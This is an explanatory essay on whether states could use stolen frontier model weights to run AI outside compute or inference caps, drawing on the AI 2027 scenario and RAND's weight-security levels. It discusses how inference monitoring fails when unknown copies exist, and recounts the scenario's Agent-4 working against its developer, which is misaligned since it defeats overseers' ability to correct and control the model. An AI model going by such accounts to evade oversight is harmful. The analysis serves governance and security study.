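# Stolen AI model weights in state data centers as a way around compute caps

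## What an inference cap limits and how stolen weights escape it

An inference cap is a legal or treaty limit on the computing power that companies or states may use to run AI models, not to build them. Its advocates fear an intelligence explosion, a rapid acceleration of AI progress that would begin once AI systems did most of the work of AI research. A handful of companies, most of them American, own the most capable models, known as frontier models. A state that wanted to escape a cap, or had never accepted one, could steal such a model and run it in its own data centers. How much that would matter depends on what the cap restricts and how compliance could be checked.

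### Weights, copies and chips

A modern AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that combines them with an input. During training, a developer runs the model over enormous amounts of data and adjusts the weights a little at a time, for weeks or months, on thousands of specialized chips. Inference is the use of the finished weights, for example to answer a question or write code. The weights fit in a file, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model without repeating the training.

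A copy is one running instance of a model, doing one stream of work. The owner makes another copy by loading the same weights onto more chips, so the number of copies depends on the chips available. Chips are commonly counted in H100 equivalents, where one equals the computing power of an Nvidia H100, a data-center chip from 2022. Newer chips count as several each.

Copies matter because they may be able to speed up AI progress by finding better algorithms. Progress comes partly from better chips and partly from better algorithms, which get more ability out of the same computation. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, cite estimates that chips improve about 1.3-fold a year for the same money, while algorithms improve about threefold. At the latter rate, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken roughly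 1,000 two years later. Finding better algorithms is intellectual work that involves having ideas, writing code, running experiments and reading the results. Scher and Thiergart think AI may take over this work relatively early.

Suppose a company has enough chips to run 10,000 copies of a model that can do AI research, and the copies need a year to find improvements that halve the computation each copy uses. The company can then run 20,000 copies on the same chips. If each halving takes one and a half times the research effort of the one before, the next takes nine months and the one after that takes under seven, so progress speeds up without any new chips. If each halving takes three times the effort of the one before, the next two take eighteen and twenty-seven months, so progress slows and no intelligence explosion follows. Estimates of how much the effort actually grows are rough. This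 calculation also leaves out experiments, which compete with the copies for the same chips.

The evidence that AI has begun to speed up its own development is mixed. In a 2026 review, analysts at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, reported that the length of the software tasks models could complete, measured in human working time, was doubling about every seven months. On one open problem in AI safety, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97 percent, against 23 percent for two human researchers given a similar five to seven days. Yet the analysts allow that full automation might only keep the present trend going, because data could run short or because gains on problems with checkable answers might not carry over to messier work. They also note that the research group Epoch AI saw no speed-up in its benchmarks as of August. In November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates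 AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Humans were still in charge of that work. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says that no model can yet build its successor without human intervention, but that one could in the near future.

### What a cap can limit

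Proposals to slow such a process fall into four kinds, and people who argue about "compute caps" often have different ones in mind.

1. A cap on training runs limits the computation that may go into making one model.
2. A cap on total inference limits all running of models, for every purpose, by a company, a country or the world.
3. A cap on research compute limits only the computing power that goes into improving AI, whether for experiments or for copies that do research. Felipe Calero's proposal for American labs is of this kind.
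4. A cap on the capability of research models leaves the amount of computing alone and limits how strong a model may be if its owner sets it to work on AI research. A waiting period, during which a new model may serve customers but may not help build its successor, is a temporary version.

A cap on total inference is the crudest of these and the easiest to check, since an inspector needs little more than a count of chips and the hours they ran. It would also restrict hospitals and banks as much as AI labs. If automated research crossed a threshold of severe risk, the IFP analysts would instead have the government encourage companies to move chips and talent out of the risky work and into inference for customers, new applications or safety research. Ordinary use of AI could then grow while the risky research slowed. But an inspector would have to know what each copy of a model was doing, and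 a copy writing code for a bank looks much like one writing code for the next training run.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, proposes two hard ceilings in *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human* (2025). Every jurisdiction hosting AI systems would limit the total computation behind a model's output to 10²⁷ FLOP (arithmetic operations) and the rate of running the model to 10²⁰ FLOP per second. He estimates that 10¹⁸ FLOP per second takes roughly 1,000 H100s doing inference, so the rate limit comes to about 100,000 H100 equivalents. Owners would have to report any model above a hundredth of either ceiling.

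The rate limit applies to each AI system, by which Aguirre means connected neural networks and other software, and there is no national cap. A state with a million H100 equivalents could run ten unconnected systems at the limit without breaking it. That suits Aguirre's aim of keeping any one system from advancing uncontrollably to superintelligence, but it only loosely constrains a national research program. It is also unclear whether ten groups of copies that read one another's results daily would still count as ten systems.

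Aguirre expects the figures to become outdated. One study he cites found that the computation needed for a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If frontier models improved at the same rate, a fixed ceiling would allow nearly sixteen times as much useful work after three years, and governments would have to keep lowering it.

Aguirre relies on the chips for enforcement. Only a few companies make advanced AI chips or the machines that produce them, and the chips can hold a secret cryptographic key. A regulator could use that key to confirm a chip's location, restrict which other chips it connects to, or license a fixed amount of inference at a time and switch a model off by withholding the next license. These controls are all in the hardware, so they don't stop a thief from running stolen weights on chips outside the scheme. Aguirre warns that even closed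 models will spread unless there is very high assurance that they will stay secure.

### Why weights matter more to an inference cap

A single large training run occupies tens of thousands of chips for months, and the chips must constantly exchange data over very fast links, which gives an inspector something to find and block. Limiting those links is one of the mechanisms that Scher and Thiergart consider most promising. A group of 128 chips might have fast connections inside the group but only a slow one to the outside. It could not efficiently join a large training run, but it could still serve text to users, which the control allows by design. Copies of a model need to exchange little data with each other, so their owner can spread them across many buildings.

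This difference is one of degree, and it is shrinking as researchers get better at training across distant sites. Scher and Thiergart consider twenty data centers with 5,000 H100s each doing the work of one with 100,000. They judge that a state determined to cheat could easily afford this even if the split added 30 percent to the cost.

Theft also affects the two kinds of cap differently. Under a training cap, a thief who takes the weights gets the result of a finished training run. This is a large gain, but it comes only once, because training a better model would take a new run of the kind that the cap forbids and inspectors look for. Under an inference cap, the restricted act is running the model, and the thief can keep doing that on every available chip. If the copies do AI research, evading the inference cap also weakens the training cap, because better algorithms reduce the compute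 needed to train the next model.

According to Scher and Thiergart, monitoring inference requires that inspectors know of every running copy of a model and that every known copy has the intended oversight in place. A stolen copy that inspectors don't know about breaks the first condition, however good the oversight of the other copies. They consider several ways to meet that condition. Developers could encrypt the weights so that only approved chips can decrypt them, but the chips may not be secure enough. Developers could also route a small part of every computation through a monitored data center, which works only if nobody else can reconstruct that part. Or governments could build restrictions into nearly all the world's AI chips, though coverage that wide is hard to reach. They think the most promising option is to keep the weights in a small number of monitored places. They list strong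 weight security among the measures that need an early start, writing that "this may be the only chance to monitor inference".

This is an engineering judgment from late 2024, not an experimental result, and the "may" is warranted because the same researchers think chip restrictions could work within a few years if enough chips carried them. They estimate that confining weights to the data center of origin would itself take one to five years to develop. It would also have to withstand insiders, including the government of the country that hosts the data center, which is much harder than keeping out hackers. Still, the core of the argument is hard to refute. Nobody can recall a file once it has leaked, and no inspection can prove that nobody kept a copy. Containment therefore has to work from the day a model exists, whereas governments can tighten a chip scheme after a failure. Work on containment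 had not got far by 2026, when the IFP analysts were still recommending that US agencies agree on guidelines for protecting weights and test them in a government facility.

### Who might run the model outside the cap

A state that has never accepted the cap is in the easiest position. It can run a stolen model openly in its largest data centers, which inspectors have no right to enter, though it may still need to hide the theft. Its limits are the number of chips it owns, the power to run them, and the skill of the engineers who have to make an unfamiliar model work on them.

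A member, a state that has accepted the cap, has to cheat in secret by running the model on undeclared clusters of AI chips. Scher and Thiergart think a state that already had the chips could probably hide clusters of 5,000, so they would rather track chips from the factory than search for buildings. Hiding keeps the operation smaller and exposes it to whistleblowers, but it also deprives foreign intelligence agencies of one of their better clues, the effects a powerful model normally has on the economy or in war. Scher and Thiergart single out AI development and cyber operations as uses that may be hard to detect, and AI development is the activity that worries advocates of a cap.

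In both cases the leak is concentrated, with the model running outside the cap on a few large clusters under one government's direction. A diffuse leak consists of many small deployments by hobbyists, firms or criminals on whatever hardware they have. They might use stolen weights that spread further than the thief intended, or an open-weight model, which anyone can download with the developer's permission. Scher and Thiergart think controlling a diffuse leak would be very difficult but might be feasible if the model needs more than about 64 cutting-edge chips. If it runs on consumer machines, they think bringing all that hardware under any authority is probably infeasible, though restrictions on data centers would still have an effect if those machines could run the model only slowly. No single user in a diffuse leak is likely to have enough chips for research on a state's scale, so the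 danger comes more from misuse, or from the possibility that the small deployments together amount to a large effort.

### Where caps stand in December 2026

No inference cap is in force. In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which over 1,300 of them have signed. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they asked for the means to coordinate later and did not call for a change of pace now. The US government has intervened in particular releases. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of another. Those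 measures restricted who could use a model but did not limit how much computing was used. In September, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

The nearest thing to a cap is Anthropic's promise, adopted as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. In the terms above, this briefly caps the capability of research models but doesn't limit the number of copies afterwards. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, but outlines federal legislation that would include a speed limit on AI improving AI. The law would require companies to make the same kind of wait, and Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. Congress has passed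 no such law. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) is scathing about Anthropic's wait in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. Häggström grants for the sake of argument that a runaway process would need six more generations of Claude, Anthropic's model; six such waits come to twelve weeks.

*Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also delayed the start of training for its next model from November to January, partly to protect that model's weights better. Without that protection, a waiting period could do harm, because a thief who took the weights on the day training ended could use the model for AI research immediately while its owner waited two weeks.

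## The stolen model in the AI 2027 scenario

The fullest published account of a state stealing a frontier model is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a forecast written as a story for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It narrates the years 2025 to 2027 almost month by month. At each point, Kokotajlo and colleagues asked what would happen next and gave numerical estimates, while admitting that much of it was guesswork. They invented an American leader, OpenBrain, and a Chinese rival, DeepCent, to avoid singling out real firms.

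### The theft

In the scenario, China has about 12 percent of the world's AI computing power in mid-2026, equivalent to some 3 million H100s. Its chips are a mix of smuggled chips, legal imports and domestic chips about three years behind the frontier. DeepCent's models trail OpenBrain's best by about six months. The Chinese leadership then starts to merge the country's AI companies into one project and sends more than 80 percent of new chips to a central zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant.

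China's intelligence agencies plan to steal OpenBrain's weights. They expect to succeed perhaps once, because OpenBrain would notice and tighten its security, so they have to choose when to act. Agent-1, the model OpenBrain uses in 2026, would speed up Chinese research by nearly 50 percent. A later model would be more useful, but by then OpenBrain's security might be too strong for them to steal it.

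In AI 2027, Chinese spies wait to steal a model until OpenBrain has Agent-2. In January 2027, Agent-2 is almost as good as the top human experts at designing and running experiments, but it only matches the 25th percentile of OpenBrain's own scientists at judging what to study. It triples the speed of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress, and the company keeps it in-house. In February, soon after OpenBrain presents it to the US government, Chinese spies and hackers steal the weights. OpenBrain's security is at Level 3 on a scale from RAND, an American research institute. Level 3 is meant to stop insiders and leading criminal groups, but a state can still get past it. The company detects the transfer and alerts the White House, but China already has the weights.

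DeepCent runs the copy mainly in the central zone, which by now holds 40 percent of China's AI computing power, or 2 million H100 equivalents drawing 2 gigawatts. The chips are of mixed makes, worse on average than OpenBrain's and harder to connect. Getting them to work well together mostly takes programming and testing, which Agent-2 is good at, so after about a month the Chinese project uses its chips almost as efficiently as the Americans use theirs. American cyberattacks on the zone do little damage because its operators have cut it off from outside networks.

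### Why the thief stays behind

By August 2027, AI multiplies the speed of research by 10 at DeepCent and by 25 at OpenBrain, and DeepCent is two months behind. The gap was six months a year earlier, and the theft helped a good deal to narrow it, along with the merger of the Chinese companies and a steady flow of stolen ideas. But at 25 times the normal pace, two months of research produces as much algorithmic progress as four years without AI, or somewhat less in practice because OpenBrain's multiplier is still climbing.

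Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute DeepCent's slower pace mainly to having less compute. In August, China has 10 percent of the world's compute, compared with 20 percent for OpenBrain and 70 percent for all American companies combined. The central zone now holds 60 percent of China's share, or about 6 percent of the world's compute.

This shortage hurts mainly by limiting experiments, and has little effect on the number of copies a rival can run. In March OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-2's successor, Agent-3, at 30 times human thinking speed, which takes only 6 percent of its compute. A rival with half the chips could run as many copies of a model that size with 12 percent of its compute, but it couldn't match OpenBrain's experiments. In September OpenBrain has 300,000 copies of a still better model thinking at about 50 times human speed, yet they speed up algorithmic progress only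 about 50-fold, because they are short of chips to test their ideas on. The thief's disadvantage therefore depends on compute for experiments remaining scarce, and on China being unable to close the gap in chips. In the story, Washington tightens its export restrictions again that summer.

The evidence is unsettled on how much AI progress depends on compute for experiments. Tom Davidson, who models how AI might accelerate its own development, notes in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that extra AI labor has already roughly doubled the pace of progress without compute becoming a bottleneck. He thinks this rules out the strongest claims that compute must hold progress back, but he finds it plausible that a bottleneck will appear later. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks more compute for experiments is a likely cause of the recent acceleration. If Tadepalli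 is right, a thief with few chips is in roughly the position the scenario describes, though the thief would do better if copies of the stolen model are clever enough to make do with fewer experiments.

The stolen copy also goes out of date almost at once, because OpenBrain updates Agent-2's weights every day. Agent-3 follows in March and Agent-4 in September. DeepCent trains its copy further, and a remaining spy passes on the design of Agent-3 and the plans for Agent-4. This helps explain how the Chinese multiplier reaches 10, when Agent-2 gave OpenBrain only 3. But DeepCent has to make each of these improvements with its smaller stock of chips.

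How quickly a stolen model falls behind depends on how fast its developer is progressing. A company working at 25 times the normal pace makes two years of ordinary progress in about a month. At twice the normal pace, roughly what METR found at Anthropic in November 2026, that takes a year. A model stolen today would therefore stay close to the frontier for much longer than Agent-2 does, though it would do less for the thief's research.

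After the theft, OpenBrain makes a second one harder. The White House adds military and intelligence staff to the company's security team. By May OpenBrain has closed many of the connections out of its data centers without slowing its research much, and another theft of the same kind would take more than three months. A larger operation, with a budget of $1 billion and a thousand specialists, could still succeed, but American intelligence agencies are confident they would detect one in advance. In August wiretaps expose the last spy, and from then on China has to train its own models. If OpenBrain had not noticed the first theft, it would have had less reason to make these changes, and the same operation might have worked again on Agent-3.

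### Would China steal only one model?

Readers doubted this part of the story. One called it naive to expect that a state with insiders at the company and a good understanding of how its models were built would get the weights only once or twice. One of the scenario's authors largely agreed, replying that a theft of Agent-3 or Agent-4 was "very plausible" and that the choice had been a toss-up. The author decided against another theft because OpenBrain and the government could quickly and cheaply make it harder and, above all, slower, and because China was only two or three months behind and would gain too little to justify the higher cost.

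The second consideration looks weak by itself, since two or three months are worth years of ordinary progress in this scenario. It is much stronger combined with the first, because stealing a model is hardly worthwhile if copying it takes longer than the thief's lag. If China starts copying Agent-3 in May and finishes in August, it gets a model from May. By then DeepCent, two months behind, already has something comparable to OpenBrain's June models.

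That reasoning holds only if the transfer stays slow, and a researcher who commented on the scenario before publication doubts that it would. He now guesses that China would have taken at least the results of the later training of Agent-3 or Agent-4, and probably the full weights. Developers have moved toward smaller models that owe more of their ability to reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and gets rewards for success. Thieves might also be able to compress what they take. Agent-3 is a file of around 10 terabytes, and limits on outgoing data would protect a file a tenth that size much less well. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) lend this some support in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. They estimated in February 2026 that no leading company had done a training run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, OpenAI's model of a year earlier, though they called their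 uncertainty extremely wide.

If the transfer took two weeks, the result of the calculation above would reverse, and each theft would bring China close to the frontier again. OpenBrain would keep its advantage in chips but lose most of its advantage in models. The same researcher points out that the story has only three main models before December 2027, by which time, according to the group's security forecast, OpenBrain can withstand attacks from even the strongest states. So the disagreement is over whether China gets one of the three models or two.

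The author who replied was less sure about sabotage. In the story, each government attacks the other's project, and the effects roughly cancel out. He thought that if attack turned out to be much easier than defense, the plot could change considerably, with both projects slowed down.

### What events have overtaken

Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note to the scenario saying that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI, and that their median forecasts were somewhat later. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace; by July, with more data, they put it at about 75 percent. The best score on a standard test of programming skill had reached 74.5 percent in mid-2025 instead of the predicted 85, and AI had sped up research less than they expected. Revenue and, on the whole, the growth of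 compute were on track. Kokotajlo had expected full automation of coding in 2029, and Lifland in the early 2030s, before the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's date forward to mid-2028.

By November, the scenario no longer seemed to be running late. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from METR's report on Anthropic that AI was already speeding up AI progress 1.7-fold, five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of this at under 4 percent. The 1.7 figure covers AI progress as a whole, so it isn't directly comparable with Agent-2's threefold speed-up, which covers only algorithmic progress. They now all think that a superhuman AI researcher will likely arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as AI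 that a company would choose, with no human researchers, over a team of the world's best humans working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

Others think this goes too far. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. Tadepalli largely confirmed METR's findings in an earlier post but has since grown less comfortable with that position, partly because extra computing power for experiments may have played a role. Tadepalli also points out that the findings concern only AI research, and that expertise in everything else may require data that AI companies can't easily collect. But skill at AI research is what matters for the theft, because a thief who wants to speed up AI research needs little else.

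The Chinese half of the scenario is harder to grade. Lifland and Kokotajlo checked the predictions for 2025, but the 12 percent share and the central zone belong to mid-2026, and the theft is set for February 2027, two months from now. Lifland and colleagues write that if American companies train a superhuman researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the recipe for training it and "maybe even the model weights". The recipe is less useful than the weights to a country short of chips, because the country would still have to do the training run.

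Harjas (2026) argues in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* that a stolen superhuman researcher would erase the American lead. The story's figures don't support this, since DeepCent gets a very capable model but remains two months behind. The lead would vanish only if China had far more chips than it does in the story or the American developer stopped improving its models.

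### What a cap would change

No inference cap is in force when China steals Agent-2, or at any later point before the story splits into its two endings. American officials begin to consider an arms control treaty only in August 2027, and Chinese overtures that month produce no agreement. Both projects run as many copies and experiments as their chips allow. Each of the three things that hold China back depends on OpenBrain racing ahead, so a cap that bound only OpenBrain would weaken all three.

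The effect on compute depends on what the cap limits. If it limited only the number of copies doing research, to 20,000 instead of 200,000, OpenBrain would keep its advantage in experiments, but DeepCent could run many more AI researchers than OpenBrain, though weaker ones. A cap on all research compute would also reduce the advantage in experiments. OpenBrain has 20 percent of the world's compute and the Chinese zone has 6 percent, so limiting OpenBrain's research to three-tenths of its chips would leave it with research compute equal to the zone's total.

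The stolen copy would also become outdated more slowly. A three-month transfer would no longer be too slow for a second theft, because the model would still be nearly current when the transfer finished. OpenBrain would also have more time to improve its security. But the forecast that it would be able to resist the strongest states by December 2027 relies on AI doing much of the security work, so a badly drafted cap could delay the defenses as well as the research.

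In September 2027, OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is working against the company and wants to shelve it. The company's leaders hesitate because DeepCent is only two months behind, in part due to the theft, and a pause could give it the lead. In one of the two endings, a committee of company and government representatives votes 6 to 4 to keep using the model.

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that people planning a slowdown should ask what the gap would become if American companies slowed. They separate what China can do with its own chips, talent and data from what it gets from the United States, through espionage among other routes. Some of what it gets would dry up as American progress slowed. Weights that China had already stolen would go on working.

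If China had also accepted a cap, it could not have hidden the Tianwan zone from inspectors. By August 2027 the zone holds 5 million H100 equivalents and draws 4 gigawatts. Scher and Thiergart thought a state could probably conceal clusters of 5,000 H100 equivalents, but China would need a thousand of these to replace the zone.

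## RAND's security levels and whether a state could take the weights

AI 2027 rates OpenBrain's security on a five-level scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a RAND report (2024). For the report, Sella Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. They asked how someone might steal a frontier model's weights, which attackers could do it, and what a company would need to stop them.

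### Five classes of attacker

Nevo and colleagues list 38 ways to get at the weights, in nine categories. Four categories are ordinary computer intrusion: running malicious code, misusing credentials, breaking access controls and going around them. The other five are attacks specific to AI, eavesdropping and other routes into isolated networks, physical entry, compromised suppliers, and the recruitment or coercion of people. The AI-specific attacks include distillation, which gives the attacker an imitation of the model rather than its weights. Attackers have already used the vast majority of the 38 in the real world.

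The experts then scored how feasible each method was for five classes of attacker, assuming a target with only basic security. Eight methods were probably out of reach for the three weaker classes but within reach of states. A company can therefore defend itself well against criminals and still be unable to stop some of an intelligence service's methods. Strength in one category also doesn't make up for weakness in another. For example, excellent software security doesn't help if a forgotten copy of the weights sits on a poorly guarded server.

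Each security level corresponds to one class of attacker and includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Commercial security products, multifactor login, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Good practice everywhere, weights kept only on servers, outside reviews |
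| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, malicious insiders | Few people with access, interfaces that make copying hard, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | Hardware limits on outgoing data, weights encrypted while in use, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on an isolated network, very few trusted suppliers, eight independent layers |

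For a state trying to get around a cap, the difference between SL4 and SL5 matters most. SL4 should stop standard operations, which the agencies it defends against can mount more than a hundred times a year. SL5 is meant to stop top-priority operations, which may involve a thousand specialists working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Even the most capable states run only a handful of these, but a model that can do AI research is an obvious candidate for one. Nevo and colleagues write that SL1 to SL4 can "likely" thwart their attackers, but for SL5 they write only that one could plausibly claim this.

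### What SL5 demands

The SL5 Task Force is a nonprofit that brings together engineers from AI companies, government security specialists and data center operators. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), its first draft standard, appeared in March 2026. It describes a company that develops and runs its most capable models on a network with no connection to the outside world. The weights stay in enclaves within that network, each confined to a single building. Only code that the company has tested and cryptographically signed may run in an enclave, and nobody may write or try out code there interactively. Researchers and AI agents work in the rest of the isolated network, where they can send requests to the models and run experiments.

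Hardware also limits how much data can leave an enclave, so that copying the weights would take too long even if nobody noticed the intruder. This works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave, as the draft acknowledges, and a company that uses its model for large-scale research could easily break that condition. Suppose one enclave runs 200,000 copies, as many as OpenBrain runs of Agent-3, and each copy writes 100 tokens a second (a token is a word fragment of about four characters). Together they produce nearly 7 terabytes of text a day before compression. If the limit let all of that out, a thief using the whole allowance could take a 10-terabyte model in a day and a half. If the copies kept their working notes inside and sent out one percent of what they wrote, the limit could be a hundred times lower, and the theft would take almost five months. Thiergart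 and colleagues suggest ways to reduce the output like this, such as removing the model's reasoning from its answers before they leave. The calculation helps explain why RAND's experts disagreed so heatedly about these limits. Some called them an extremely useful safeguard with little effect on legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm that work.

Staff who worked near the weights would enter through interlocking doors into rooms with radio shielding and, where safety rules allowed, no windows. They could bring in no wireless devices, cameras or microphones, and two people with the highest clearance would have to be present at all times. The company would screen these people again every 13 months and place restrictions on them after they left. It would move large amounts of data between sites on encrypted physical media, which might make it infeasible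 to train one model across several sites.

Current chips don't meet SL5 either. It calls for chips that keep the weights encrypted everywhere except inside the processor, even when an attacker controls the rest of the computer. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on the computer's main processor to isolate their memory, and commercial chip makers don't try to protect against physical attack. Adding these protections takes years, so AI companies have to ask for them while the chips are still being designed.

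People disagree about how much of a company would have to work this way. In AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), Nevo says that most work at an AI company doesn't require direct access to the full weights, so the strictest rules would apply only to small groups. Some of RAND's experts insisted that the number of people with access must fall to the low tens, while others thought that unnecessary or infeasible. In a talk, *Security* (2025), Lisa Thiergart, who leads the task force with Phil Reiner, warned against simply copying government practice. She said that US clearances take too long, AI companies depend heavily on foreign staff, and strict separation of information would reduce productivity too much. She considered it an open question whether a company could keep running its models at SL5 at all.

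The task force wants companies to be able to adopt SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. It chose to start with the slowest items, such as buildings, chips and vetting programs. But in their November 2026 update, Lifland and colleagues judged that a superhuman AI researcher would likely arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. If both schedules hold, a company will spend at least several months, and perhaps two years, owning a model worth stealing in a top-priority operation before it can protect the model against one.

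### Where the companies stand

There is little public evidence about how secure AI companies are. In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most frontier companies were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, that a few very advanced ones might be starting on SL4, and that some were much lower. This was her informal judgment from working with the companies, and it is now a year and a half old. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that some developers have committed to protecting weights against criminal syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public commitment about security.

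Anthropic has published more about its security than most developers. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the stricter protections, called ASL-3, that it introduced with the release of Claude Opus 4. Despite the similar name, ASL-3 security covers less than RAND's SL3. A few days before the release, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that ASL-3 must stop, arguing that the dangers from its models at that point didn't depend on such people stealing weights. That reasoning would fail under an inference cap, because a single insider working for a state could hand over everything the state needed to run the model outside the cap. Anthropic's security may well have improved since then. Its decision to delay its next training run, partly to protect the weights better, suggests that it wasn't satisfied with the security it had.

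The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, sets a threshold for automated research. Anthropic would reach it if its models could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or if automation dramatically accelerated AI progress. Beyond that point, the company recommends that every frontier developer be able to make a strong argument that even people backed by top-tier states could not use stolen weights to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic thinks this would likely require security roughly in line with SL4.

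Anthropic recommends this to the whole industry but doesn't promise to do it alone. Before February 2026, readers generally understood the policy to mean that the company would pause development if it couldn't protect sufficiently capable models from state-backed attackers. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research center GovAI, explains that the company now thinks some of its old commitments make sense only if competitors match them, because it would otherwise fall behind. On its own, Anthropic plans "moonshot" research into unusual ways of stopping the best-resourced attackers, and it had chosen and begun two such projects by April 2026, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*. The company keeps some details of its current protections secret to avoid helping attackers.

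The recommendation leaves two gaps if the aim is to stop states from using stolen weights to get around a compute cap. SL4 should stop the standard operations of state agencies, but a state that badly wanted a model able to automate AI research would put more effort into stealing it than a standard operation involves. Anthropic also says that developers needn't defend their weights against actors bound by a credible safety regime. But a member of a regime that caps inference would still have a reason to steal weights, because it could run the stolen model on an undeclared cluster.

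Holden Karnofsky, who led the drafting of version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, gives his personal views in the commentary *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He recalls having thought weight security against states "robustly unachievable" if transformative AI arrived very soon. He writes that Anthropic's leadership sees a reasonable probability of reaching, within two years, capabilities that would likely cross the relevant thresholds. Karnofsky sees no plausible path to such security in that time except a pause, potentially for years, or security measures so strict that they would slow the company about as much. In one online discussion of the policy, a commenter quoted a post as saying that robustness to state-backed hacking was unachievable, but the policy's July version contains no such statement.

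That objection applies to one company slowing down while its rivals carry on. A cap on all the leading companies would remove much of the problem, since no rival could overtake a company while it built secure facilities. Designing new chips and vetting staff would take just as long, but companies would have more time to do both before they had a model worth a top-priority operation to steal.

### Could any company stop a top-priority operation?

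RAND's experts disagreed more about stronger attackers. Their opinions on SL4 and SL5 ranged from thinking SL3 measures were enough against anyone to thinking no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation. Nevo and colleagues concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably take help from national security agencies. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, still describes protecting weights against top-tier adversaries as one of the field's hardest problems.

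In an online exchange, an AI safety researcher proposed that security should have an 80 to 90 percent chance of stopping a state from stealing the weights over two years, even if the state made them one of its three most important cyber targets of the year. The researcher treats this as roughly equivalent to SL5 and thinks companies need it once AI speeds up AI research tenfold. A commenter with a background in formal security replied that nobody could expect to protect a file in use that well against such an opponent. The commenter also thought that RAND's list leaves out several standard espionage techniques, and that companies would never accept the isolation and control over suppliers that SL5 requires. In the commenter's experience, organizations that were told what real assurance would take usually refused, then installed something much weaker and treated it as equivalent.

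Whether a state could take the weights depends partly on how the company uses them. Nevo told AI Frontiers that there is no reliable way to connect a system to the internet and be sure that nobody can extract its weights. A company that serves a model to millions of customers runs it in many connected data centers, and a thief needs to reach only the least protected one. The US government's use of Claude on classified material shows little about how safe the weights are, because Anthropic also keeps weights on servers that ordinary customers use.

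A company can isolate a model much more thoroughly if it uses the model only for its own research. It would lose the income from selling access and would first have to build the facilities, which one participant in the debate over Anthropic's policy thought would halt frontier training for months, if not years. Internal research models are still the most promising case for SL5, and they are the models that a cap on research compute would cover. A cap could therefore require companies to keep their strongest research models off the internet, which would make those models easier to protect and inspect.

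Even if companies passed the researcher's test, a cap could remain vulnerable, because a state needs only one good model. Suppose a state mounted a top-priority operation against each of five companies with comparable models, and the outcomes were independent. If each company had an 80 percent chance of holding out for two years, there would be a 33 percent chance that all five did. At 90 percent each, the chance would be 59 percent. Perhaps no state could run five such operations at once, and it would probably target the weakest company instead. Either way, the average level of security is a poor guide to whether a state could use stolen weights to get around a cap. The risk would be lower if fewer companies had frontier models or fewer sites held their weights.

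The skeptics seem to be right about the next year or two. Companies probably remain well short of SL5, its supporters don't expect it before 2028, and even their draft doesn't settle whether private companies can vet people well enough. A highly capable state that made stealing one model a top priority in 2027 would more likely than not get the weights. The longer term is less certain, because the hardest requirements are isolated facilities and better chips, and companies could have both if they started early enough.

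### Known thefts and the October 2026 incidents

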